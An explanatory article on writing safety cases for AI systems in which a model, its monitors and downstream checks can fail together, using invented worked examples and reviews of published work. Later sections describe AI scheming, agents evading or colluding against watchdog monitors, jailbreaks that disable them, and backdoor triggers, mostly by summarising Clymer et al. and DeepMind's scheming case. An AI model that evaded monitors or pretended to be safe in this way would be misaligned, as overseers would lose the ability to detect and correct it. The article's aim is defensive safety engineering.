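# Safety cases for AI models, monitors and downstream systems that can fail together

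## What a safety case must show when components depend on one another

A safety case is an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and defence have written safety cases for decades, and leading AI developers have included the idea in their safety policies since 2024. An AI product seldom consists of a model alone. A second program may check what the model does, and other software or people then act on the result. Testing each part separately can show how often that part fails, but not how often all the parts fail on the same occasion. When several checks stand between a mistake and its consequences, the amount of harm that gets through depends on how often they all fail together.

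### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators stopped relying on detailed design rules and set goals instead, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to argue that the plant met them. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash.

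*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the developer must show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope specifies which version of the system the case covers, who may use it and which safeguards are running. The reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them that it is safe enough.

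The argument in a safety case is structured as a tree. Sub-claims jointly imply a single top claim, such as "the train is safe", and the evidence at the bottom consists of test results, field records and analyses. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also lists "side claims", which justify a step in the argument rather than describe the system directly. Side claims are easy to overlook. For example, if two sub-claims each give the failure rate of one check, deriving a failure rate for the pair requires an assumption about how the checks relate, even if the safety case never states it as a side claim.

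A safety case needs an argument connecting its evidence to its claims, because a test report does not explain why its result is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one published AI template for offering evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack without such an argument. The paper also objects that AI developers tend to build their safety cases at deployment, from tests that found nothing wrong, whereas older industries start at the design stage and continue until the system is retired. That objection has some force here because developers create many dependencies early, for instance when they build a model and its monitor on the same base model, and tests at the end may never reveal them.

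A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, undermines a claim or a step in the case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. People who write a case want it to succeed and tend to read the evidence in its favor, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety case, requires a systematic and documented search for defeaters. One method is to write a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false.

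A safety case does not guarantee a good outcome. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan found that safety cases can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted the method because it seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

### A model, a monitor and a downstream system

The model is the AI component whose behaviour is in question. A monitor is a component (another model, a rule set or a person) that inspects another component's behaviour and can raise an alarm or stop an action. It has many other names in the literature, including "safety kernel", "safety bag" and "emergency layer" (*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, 2024). Some monitors read an output before anything acts on it. Others watch the state of the plant or vehicle and step in late, which gives the AI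 more freedom but only works if the situation changes slowly enough. A downstream system is the software, equipment or organisation that acts on the model's output, and it may have its own check.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company lets an AI agent administer its computer systems. The agent proposes 1,000,000 actions a year, such as deleting files or changing who can open them, and 1,000 of these are harmful, such as destroying a live customer database. A monitor reads every proposed action and can block it. The downstream system is the software that carries out the actions, and it runs its own check first. Harm occurs if both checks miss a harmful action.

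The miss rate of a check is the share of harmful actions that it fails to stop, so a monitor that notices a harmful action but reacts too late has still missed it. Suppose the company has run each check separately on all 1,000 harmful actions, and each missed 10% of them. The top claim of its safety case depends on the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that every check in the set fails to stop, rather than on either figure alone.

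### How the checks can come to fail together

A cascade is a failure in one component that causes or worsens a failure in another. Suppose the monitor stamps each action it passes as "cleared", and the downstream check saves time by skipping half its tests on stamped actions. A mistake by the monitor then weakens the check meant to catch it. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, show how a safety case can deal with this. In one of their designs, an AI runs an industrial process, and a monitor hands control back to the older, proven control logic when the process nears its limits. The case must show that the monitor reacts in time, that the old logic can then keep the process safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail. They think engineers regularly handle claims of that last kind, though the claims are not trivial.

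A common-cause failure occurs when two or more components fail because of one shared cause. Both checks in the invented system might use the same inventory to look up which databases are live. If the inventory is a month out of date, both will approve deleting a database that went live last week, even though neither check has influenced the other. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of the car industry's safety standard, gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and shuts down if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift in the same way, the difference stays small and the system doesn't detect the error. ISO also allows that a cascade may be the root of a common-cause failure. For example, the agent might corrupt the inventory that both checks read.

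Shared difficulty occurs when separately built components fail on the same cases because those cases are hard for all of them. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder called "temp_old" that holds the only backup of the payroll. Nothing in the text of the command shows this, so two checks built by different teams that share no code or data will both tend to let it through. This kind of dependence is the easiest to leave out of a safety case because an engineer looking for shared parts would find none.

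### Why multiplying miss rates requires independence

Two events are statistically independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Only then does the probability of both equal the product of the separate probabilities. Without independence the general rule still holds:

joint miss rate = (miss rate of the monitor) × (miss rate of the downstream check on the actions the monitor missed)

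The company measured its downstream check on all 1,000 harmful actions, but in operation the only harmful actions that reach it are the 100 that got past the monitor. Multiplying the two measured rates assumes that those 100 are no harder for the downstream check to catch than the rest.

If they are no harder, the check misses 10 of them. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the company should expect 10 harms a year. The full set of harmful actions then splits up like this:

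| | Downstream check would stop it | Downstream check would miss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor stops it | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Monitor misses it | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Testing each check separately supports only the totals in the margins. The four inner cells come entirely from the assumption of independence, which nobody in the example has checked. Suppose the downstream check misses 30 of the 100 actions that got past the monitor, because they are the subtle ones, and 70 of the other 900. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, and every test the company has run gives the same result, but there are now 30 harms a year instead of 10. The number could also be lower than 10 if each check is good at what the other is bad at. A worst-case calculation can show how large the bottom inner cell could be given the known facts, but finding its actual size requires measurement.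 Even if the figure is 10, nobody can judge whether the system is safe until somebody has said how many harms a year they will accept.

According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), this multiplication shortcut is the standard justification for stacking checks on the actions of AI agents.

Engineering standards address the problem, but they use "independence" differently from statisticians. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, an explainer on an earlier edition of the car standard, quotes a definition of dependent failures as those whose combined probability is not the "simple product" of their separate probabilities. This matches the statistical idea, but the explainer then divides dependent failures into only two kinds, cascades and common-cause failures, and treats components as independent if neither kind leads to the violation of a safety goal. The general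 industrial standard, IEC 61508, takes a similar approach. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), it requires "sufficient independence" between a machine-learning component and its monitor, and engineers must analyse both kinds of failure and remove their causes. They may then treat the machine-learning component as not safety-related, and the monitor must meet the whole safety requirement.

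Shared difficulty fits awkwardly into this scheme. The hard case could count as a common cause, since it is an outside event that defeats both checks. But a team searching the design for shared parts and knock-on effects will probably not list "commands that look harmless" among the causes to remove, and it is hard to see how anyone would remove them. The team can therefore conclude that two checks are independent in the engineering sense and still be wrong to multiply their miss rates.

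### The model's share in the monitor's miss rate

Besides the dependence between the two checks, there is one between the model and the monitor. The table doesn't show it separately because the monitor's 10% miss rate already reflects it. That rate applies to the mix of harmful actions this model produces. Another model would make different mistakes, and a hand-written test set would contain a different mix again, so the monitor's miss rate on either could differ.

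In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call it "illusory" to estimate a controller's rate of dangerous situations and a monitor's miss rate separately and multiply the two. They tested this in a driving simulator, where a neural network drove the car and a monitor triggered emergency braking using a laser scanner that the network did not use. They saved the network at five stages of training, ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, and replayed the runs with the monitor active.

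In normal traffic without the monitor, the car crashed 0.50 times per kilometre with the second version of the network and 0.29 times with the fifth. The monitor had not changed, but it prevented 76% of the crashes with the second version and only 57% with the fifth. The crash rate with the monitor on was therefore about the same for both versions, at 0.12 per kilometre for the second and about 0.125 for the fifth. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that training had taught the network to deal with situations the monitor could also have handled, so the remaining crashes were ones the monitor was bad at preventing. Someone who updated the network's crash rate but kept the monitor's old success rate would have underestimated crashes by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

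The car was crude and unrealistically dangerous throughout, and the paper presents its numbers only as proof that the effect can occur. That is enough to mean a safety case can't assume the effect is absent. In the invented company, a retrained agent might propose 500 harmful actions a year, down from 1,000. If the monitor misses 25% of the new ones, 125 get past it, up from 100, even though the agent has improved and the monitor has not changed.

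### Two meanings of "propagation"

In the system, a failure propagates when it moves from one component to another. For example, a monitor makes an error, a downstream check becomes less strict as a result, and a database is lost. This can happen whether or not anyone has written a safety case. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes modelling such causal links between faults and failures as the "underlying science" of safety analysis.

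In the argument, propagation means that a doubt about one claim spreads to the claims above it. Under the strict rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim counts as unsupported while any doubt about it, called a defeater, remains open. So does every claim above it, up to the top, and any probability attached to those claims is meaningless. Those making the case must gather evidence until they have either refuted the defeater or confirmed it. If they confirm it, they must change the argument or the system.

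A fault tree, the standard diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, deals with the first kind of propagation. Defeaters belong to the second because, as Gohar and colleagues point out, they target weaknesses in the argument. A defeater can remove support from a claim even if the failure it describes never happens. For example, a reviewer of the invented company's case might write "unless both checks rely on the same inventory". The checks may not share an inventory, in which case no failure will ever spread that way. But until the company finds out, there is no support for the claim that the checks fail independently, the joint miss rate of 1%, the figure of 10 harms a year, or the top claim that rests on that figure. The claim that the monitor on its own misses 10% of this agent's harmful actions keeps whatever support it had.

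## Finding the paths by which a failure can spread

A reviewer can write "unless both checks rely on the same inventory" only after noticing that this is possible. Safety engineers find such possibilities by mapping the system and then examining it with one or more standard methods. Each method starts from a different point, which affects the paths an engineer is likely to overlook.

### Drawing the map

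The work goes in this order:

1. List the components, including people, data stores and suppliers.
2. Draw what each component consumes and produces.
3. Ask how each output can be wrong.
4. Trace each wrong output to every component that consumes it.
5. List what the components share, even where no data passes between them.

For the invented company, the first two steps might produce this table:

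| Component | Consumes | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Staff requests, company documents, the inventory | Proposed actions, each with a stated reason |
| Monitor | Proposed actions, the agent's reasons, the inventory | Blocks, alerts and "cleared" stamps |
| Downstream check | Proposed actions, the stamps, the inventory | Blocks and go-aheads |
| Execution software | Go-aheads | Changes to files, databases and permissions |
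| Inventory | Reports from staff and from the execution software | A list of live databases |
| On-call engineer | Alerts from the monitor | Commands to suspend the agent |

The table already shows that three components read the inventory, and that the agent's own actions eventually alter it.

Deciding how finely to divide the system is hard. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content-moderation service. An outside auditor sees one component, while its developers see a model, several filters, a review queue and a layer of customer settings. If the company buys its monitor, the monitor's single row in the table could hide a model that the agent also uses. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, suggest thinking in layers, from hardware and power up through system software, models and data to the agents at the top.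 They expect failures to travel upwards more often than downwards, because the upper layers depend on the lower ones. They describe mapping the dependencies between layers as an open research problem.

For the third step, engineers can use a method from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a list of prompt words. McDermid and colleagues list omission, commission, too much and "other than". Applied to the monitor, omission means that no verdict arrives, and commission means that a stamp appears on an action the monitor never read. "Too much" could be so many alerts that the engineer stops reading them, and "other than" could be a stamp that belongs to a different action. The fourth step is to ask what each consumer does in response. If the downstream check treats a missing verdict as permission, a monitor that has silently stopped will let every action through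 to a weakened check.

The fifth step is necessary because some paths do not follow the flow of data. McDermid and colleagues mention an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines. The lines have different functions but run close enough together for the same debris to hit them. In the company, the agent and the monitor might run on one server, where a runaway job started by the agent could use up the memory the monitor needs.

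### Working backwards and forwards from a failure

To draw a fault tree, an engineer starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. A small one for the company looks like this:

- **A harmful action is carried out** (requires all three)
  - The agent proposes a harmful action
  - The monitor lets it through (requires either)
    - The inventory is out of date
    - The monitor misjudges the action for a reason of its own
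  - The downstream check lets it through (requires any one)
    - The inventory is out of date
    - The check skips the test that would have caught the action, because of the "cleared" stamp
    - The check misjudges the action for a reason of its own

The next task is to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that let a harmful proposal through. There are three here. In the first, the monitor and the downstream check both misjudge the action. In the second, the monitor misjudges it and the downstream check skips the relevant test. The third contains only the out-of-date inventory, which is enough to make both checks fail. Designers try to remove any such single point of failure.

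The tree can also include numbers. Suppose 20 of the year's 1,000 harmful actions target databases that are missing from the inventory, and both checks miss all 20. Each check also misses 80 of the other 980, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. If the checks are independent on those 980, both will miss about 6.5 of them (980 × 80/980 × 80/980). The company should then expect about 26.5 harms a year, compared with the 10 it would calculate by multiplying the overall miss rates.

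A fault tree contains only the causes that someone thought of. This one lists the two misjudgements as separate events, although the folder called "temp_old" would trigger both. An engineer who noticed this could add "the command looks harmless" as a cause under each check. A basic fault tree also doesn't record order, so it doesn't show that the stamp exists only because the monitor has already passed the action.

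An event tree works in the opposite direction, starting with an initiating event, here a harmful proposal, and branching at each check according to whether the check works. This suits a system with checks in sequence, and it shows that the second branching needs the downstream check's miss rate on the actions the monitor missed. It is less useful for showing why two checks fail together, because a shared cause shows up only in the branch probabilities. It also needs a recognisable first event, which a slow decline in the quality of human review doesn't have.

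In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out how each failure would affect the system. An entry for the inventory would read "live database missing", followed by the effects on the agent, the monitor and the downstream check. Engineers who check everything that uses the inventory will therefore find this shared cause without having suspected it. But they normally consider one failure at a time in FMEA, so they can miss harm that requires two unrelated failures. They can also miss the inventory altogether if they list only the parts their team built.

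With a failure propagation notation, the engineer writes rules for how each component handles a faulty input. The component may pass the fault on, block it or turn it into a different kind of fault, and it may also create faults of its own. In the company, a missing inventory entry causes the monitor to stamp "cleared" wrongly, and the wrong stamp causes the downstream check to skip a test. Software can chain these rules together across a large system, and when one component changes, the engineer has to rewrite only its rules. But the rules assume that a component responds predictably to a given kind of fault. A language model that receives a wrong document may repeat the error, detect it or introduce a new one, and its response may vary from day to day.

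The car safety standard ISO 26262 calls for dependent failure analysis. The engineer starts from the safety argument and identifies the components whose independence it relies on, then looks for ways that one's failure could cause another's and for causes that could make them fail together. The company would therefore examine the monitor and the downstream check as a pair, including their data, suppliers, hardware and designers. This focuses the search on the pairs that matter to the safety claim. Like any search for shared parts, though, it can miss cases that are difficult for both components.

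### A control loop in which nothing has failed

Some accidents happen even though every component worked as designed. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) look for ways such accidents could happen in an AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They define loss of control as a situation in which staff can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They do not use fault trees, event trees or failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) because these methods focus on the failures of individual parts.

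One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The engineer draws the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The engineer then looks for ways a command could be unsafe, such as being given at the wrong moment or not at all, and asks what could cause each one. In Carlucci and colleagues' model, safety staff can shut down an agent, but the command might come after the agent has done its damage, either because the warning sat in a queue or because staff saw it at once but were delayed by the company's approval procedure.

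The invented company has a similar loop. The controller is the on-call engineer, the command is to suspend the agent, the process is the agent together with the execution software, and the feedback is the monitor's alerts. The agent proposes 1,000,000 actions a year, or about 1.9 a minute. Suppose alerts reach the engineer in batches every 30 minutes, and getting approval for a suspension takes another 10. The agent can then propose about 76 more actions after the first alert. If it has misread a request and is working through a list of databases to delete, many of those actions will be harmful, and the two checks may not stop them all.

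In this story the monitor raised the alarm, the engineer made the right decision and the suspend command worked, so a fault tree built from component failures would omit this path. STPA produces a requirement on the whole loop, such as pausing the agent automatically at the first alert.

STPA doesn't estimate how often these failures will happen, and it covers only the loops that analysts have drawn. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different ones. They built their model from public documents about several AI developers, and they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice. They also used a language model to suggest scenarios, so they regard the results as a list for developers to check against their own systems.

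### A checklist of shared causes

For AI systems, the fifth step of the map needs a longer list than "same power supply, same factory". The following questions apply to every pair of components that a safety case treats as separate:

| Shared cause | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Base model | Did developers build both components from the same pre-trained model, or with the same training method? |
| Training data | Do their training data or labels overlap? |
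| Context and retrieved evidence | Do both read the same documents or data feeds, or the agent's own explanation? |
| Tools | Do both call the same search service, scanner or database? |
| Infrastructure | Do both need the same servers, network or login system? |
| Staff | Do the same people write the rules, set the alarm levels and review the results? |
| Feedback | Does the output of one later train, test or configure the other? |

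McDermid and colleagues single out the first two. They argue that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and that fine-tuning a general-purpose model to guard another copy of itself may leave both with the same weakness. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when components fail at the same time and in the same way, like the two temperature sensors that drift together. The argument about AI models is an engineering judgement, and McDermid and colleagues report no test of it.

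The agent's explanation belongs in the third row because reviewers often receive it together with the action. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a human reviewer who reads the agent's reasons first may confirm the stated intention without independently examining the code, and that this could happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

Staff are easy to leave off a technical diagram. In the coding-agent model, one group sets the agent's permissions, the review rules and the monitor's alert levels. Carlucci and colleagues study the effects using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to the permissions, delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while the workload grows. Each decision could be reasonable,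 but all of them weaken control in response to the same pressures (getting work done, too many false alarms, growing trust in the agent), so several safeguards can deteriorate together.

Feedback can create a dependence between components that started out separate. Suppose the company trains the agent on past actions, using the monitor's "cleared" stamps as labels for good behaviour. The harmful actions that the monitor missed are then also labelled good. Training therefore discourages the harmful actions that the monitor recognises and encourages the ones it doesn't, so the monitor's miss rate can rise even though nobody has changed the monitor. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower version, in which the company comes to judge an agent's later work against the agent's own earlier code, tests and documentation. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests will come to contain it.

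### Votes that rest on the same evidence

Some companies have several AI reviewers vote on a proposed action, which goes ahead if enough of them approve. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) list the possible faults in such a system, such as a stale data feed or a broken tool, and work out which reviewers each fault can reach. Their measure, the structural epistemic cut, is the smallest number of faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve the action. If three of five reviewers must approve and one stale feed reaches three of them, the cut is 1.

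If approval takes *m* votes and no fault reaches more than *r* reviewers, the cut is at least *m*/*r* (rounded up) and at most *m*, because each reviewer can also fail alone. Adding reviewers while *m* stays the same can't raise the cut, because the original three still have enough votes to approve. To raise it, the company would need to require more approvals or give the reviewers separate evidence.

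The size of the cut depends on how far back the map goes. Suppose two reviewers must both approve, and each queries a different service. The cut is 2 if the map stops at the services, but 1 if it shows that both services read the same database. He and Yu prove that discovering shared ancestry can only lower the cut or leave it unchanged, so an incomplete map tends to make the system look safer than it is. In the invented company, the monitor and the downstream check resemble the two reviewers, with the inventory as their shared source. If the downstream check counted live connections to a database instead of using the inventory, a stale inventory would no longer defeat both.

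He and Yu also ran a simulation in which two approvals out of three were enough and one source of evidence was faulty:

| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| One model, three copies | Shared | 97.3% |
| Three different models | Shared | 96.8% |
| One model, three copies | Separate | 6.7% |
| Three different models | Separate | 6.7% |

Using different models may still be worthwhile, because the simulation left out any fault common to a family of models. Its reviewers were simple random processes. Once a fault reached them, each failed with a set probability, independently of the others. The simulation shows that the program behaves as the theory predicts. He and Yu have specified a benchmark of 120 tasks for studying real models, but they report no results from it. In one task, a faulty feed shows no activity on a database copy that is still handling three queries,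 while two other sources report the activity correctly.

The cut is also a count of faults, and He and Yu are explicit that a high one doesn't establish a probability of safety.

### Paths that cross company boundaries

A company's map of its own system usually doesn't cover its suppliers' systems. Neumann and Singh call the accumulation of effects along the AI supply chain a "cascade". This is broader than the engineering sense of the word, because no component has to fail. They describe a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and another model writes a response to match that classification. A moment of stress ends in a formal report, even though each component may have done roughly what its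 supplier intended.

In a component cascade, effects build up from one part of a system to the next. These effects are hard to find when there is also a stakeholder cascade, in which different organisations control different parts, because each organisation generally sees only what it manages. Publishing a model's weights does not solve this, since the filters and instructions that other companies have added around the model may stay hidden. The invented company therefore can't complete the checklist alone. It has to ask the monitor's supplier which base model the monitor uses, and the answer becomes a claim that the company's safety case must support.

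Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual, and the chatbot is an illustration, so neither shows how often such effects cause harm. They also point out that an agent may choose its tools while it works, creating connections that last for a single task and don't appear on any diagram. If the invented company ran two agents that were meant to work separately, both might find the same file-sharing tool and use it to exchange messages, a path that a map of the intended design would not show.

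### Safety techniques that fail under the same conditions

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to handle joint failure in AI safety cases. In its example, several "watchdog" models check an agent's actions, so a catastrophe requires all the models to misbehave at once. The developer first measures how often uncorrelated infractions (violations of a required safety property) occur and argues that they are too rare to coincide. The developer then lists everything that could cause correlated infractions and argues that each cause is unlikely.

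Clymer and colleagues name five causes:

- The watchdogs make similar mistakes because they had similar training data.
- The agent finds a strategy that gets past all of the watchdogs.
- A jailbreak, an input designed to defeat a model's safeguards, makes the agent misbehave and disables the watchdogs.
- Someone has trained the models to misbehave when they see a secret trigger.
- The models pretend to be safe until they can all defect together.

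The second and fifth causes involve an AI working against its checks. Carlucci and colleagues' FRAM analysis excludes this by assumption, and a search for shared parts may also miss it, so a team should add deliberate evasion to its checklist.

The 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues contains no experiments. They describe its list as illustrative and probably incomplete, and they call the agent-and-watchdog arrangement "particularly dubious" because its members share so many inputs. They hoped that joint failure would be less plausible in larger groups of AI systems that check one another. He and Yu's proof weakens that hope, since a larger group offers no extra protection if one piece of evidence can still determine the decision. The 2024 proposal is more persuasive about warning signs. Developers who expand a system's use in stages may see uncorrelated infractions become more common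 before several happen at once, whereas correlated infractions might happen together without that warning.

Using several alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend) adds little protection if they all fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) therefore compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or a tendency of AI systems to collude.

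Three of the techniques fit easily into current practice: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, including that a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, and that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. They describe two other techniques as complementary: debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity. These two still share one condition, that the model generalises dangerously from its safety training.

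These entries are judgements based on argument and earlier literature, and Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory. Their text and table do not always match. Iterated amplification is marked in the table as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Even when two techniques share a condition, they may fail on different cases or at different rates. If the invented company's agent and monitor both learned from human feedback, the comparison gives the company a reason to test whether the two make the same mistakes, but it doesn't provide a number for the fault tree.

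## Writing claims that hold when components are combined

If the invented company buys its monitor, it has to rely partly on the supplier's claims about it. In older industries, the standard practice is for the supplier to write a safety case for the part alone. The firm that installs the part, called the integrator, then uses that case as one branch of the safety case for the whole system. This works only if the supplier's claims remain true when the part runs with the rest of the system.

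### What the supplier hands over

An integrator needs four things from a component's safety case:

- **Guarantee:** what the component does, and how reliably.
- **Conditions of use:** the circumstances in which the guarantee holds.
- **Known failure modes:** the ways the component can fail even when it is used correctly.
- **Integrator's duties:** what the integrator must do, and show that it has done, to meet the conditions.

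Under the car standard ISO 26262, a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind is called a "safety element out of context". The maker of a brake controller, for example, may not know which car it will go into, so it has to assume a range of supply voltages and record this as an assumption of use. The carmaker then checks whether the assumption is true of its car. Under the general industrial standard IEC 61508, the supplier provides similar information in a safety manual. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends both as examples for AI developers to follow, along with the "safety application conditions" of the railway standard EN 50129.

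The guarantee is an "if ... then" statement. The supplier provides evidence that the component behaves as promised if certain conditions hold, and the integrator provides evidence that those conditions hold in the combined system. If nobody has checked the conditions, the guarantee adds nothing to the system's safety case, however good the supplier's tests were.

### A claim for the monitor

In the fault-tree example, the monitor missed 80 of the 980 harmful actions that did not involve a database missing from the inventory, or 8.2%. A claim for the monitor could look like this:

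| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | Monitor version 2 misses no more than 8.2% of the harmful actions that agent version 5 proposes. |
| Conditions of use | The inventory lists every live database. The agent keeps its present tools and permissions. No action runs before the monitor has returned a verdict. |
| Known failure modes | The monitor passes deletions of live databases that are missing from the inventory. It often passes harmful commands that look harmless. A "cleared" stamp means only that the monitor found nothing wrong. |
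| Integrator's duties | Compare the inventory with live connections every day. Block any action that has no verdict. Run every downstream test on stamped actions. Measure the miss rate again after any change to the agent or the monitor. Run the downstream check on the test actions that the monitor missed. |

The company's present design breaks one of these duties because its downstream check skips half its tests on stamped actions. The company must either change the check or stop relying on the claim. The monitor's miss rate also depends on whether the inventory condition holds. If the inventory deteriorated until 100 of the 1,000 harmful actions involved databases missing from it, the same monitor would miss all 100 and about 73 of the other 900, a miss rate of about 17%.

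The last duty exists because the company needs the joint miss rate, which it can't calculate from a percentage for the monitor alone. The supplier has to either give the company the test actions the monitor missed or run the company's check on them.

A supplier that had never seen the company's agent couldn't promise a miss rate of 8.2%, because a monitor's miss rate depends on the mistakes it has to catch, as Terrosi and colleagues found using a driving simulator. The supplier could instead report the miss rate on its own test set, describe what the set contains, and leave the company to repeat the measurement with the company's agent.

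Keeping to a fixed version may also be difficult. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that outside suppliers may update the models an AI product depends on, and that the product owner does not control these updates. The company would therefore need a contract that fixes the version, or a reliable way to detect changes to it.

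### The DeepMind case and its external review

A customer might hope to reuse the safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. DeepMind argued that the model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm this way, even if it tried.

DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of a top human and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness includes knowing how people have deployed the model and how they oversee it. DeepMind cited tests on simplified tasks as evidence that the model lacks both abilities, though the argument requires it to lack only one.

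*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review that took about four person-months, with little contact with DeepMind. The reviewers praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, but they couldn't tell exactly what it covered. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram rules out severe harm of any kind, whereas the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the "model" included the tools and memory around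 it.

The reviewers also found problems with the logic. DeepMind required exceptional stealth on the grounds that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found that this claim rested on an analogy with employees, without worked examples or data, and they offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code that ran for 45 minutes.

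The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, so neither shows what a scheming model could do. Knight Capital's loss is also below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure is still a good counterexample to the general claim about people under ordinary oversight. Without that claim, DeepMind needs another reason to think a model would have to be exceptionally stealthy.

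The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. They also found steps with no stated justification and defeaters that DeepMind had raised but left open. They held the case to the standard they thought appropriate for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research.

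### RobotCorp's attempt to reuse the case

In a trial reported in August 2026, Barrett and colleagues tested whether a customer could build on DeepMind's safety case. For 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. It considers a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty unacceptable, and wants the chance that three months' use will lead to such harm to be below 1 in 10,000.

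The harm threshold was one obstacle, because a case that rules out losses above $1 billion gives no assurance about a loss of $20 million. RobotCorp would also have inherited the defeaters that DeepMind had left open.

The assumptions about oversight were a deeper problem. DeepMind made its claim for use inside Google, where it could assume that certain people and controls would oversee the model, but RobotCorp would get the model without them. Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's "inability" case was really a control case, meaning an argument that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it. Oversight was therefore a condition of use, but DeepMind had not described it in enough detail for a customer to reproduce.

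The team first adopted DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on human employees, but withdrew it because it contained no quantity that a measurement could contradict. They replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp could test by having staff plant harmful changes in the code. The review process would have to catch at least a stated share of these changes without raising too many false alarms. The claim applies to one combination of model version, supporting software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but can't merge it into the product until RobotCorp has repeated the tests.

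The team gave half of the permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 to harms that involve human malice. They split the other half, for harms that don't, equally between mistakes and scheming, which left 1 in 40,000 for scheming. Adding these figures is safe whether or not the sources of harm are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

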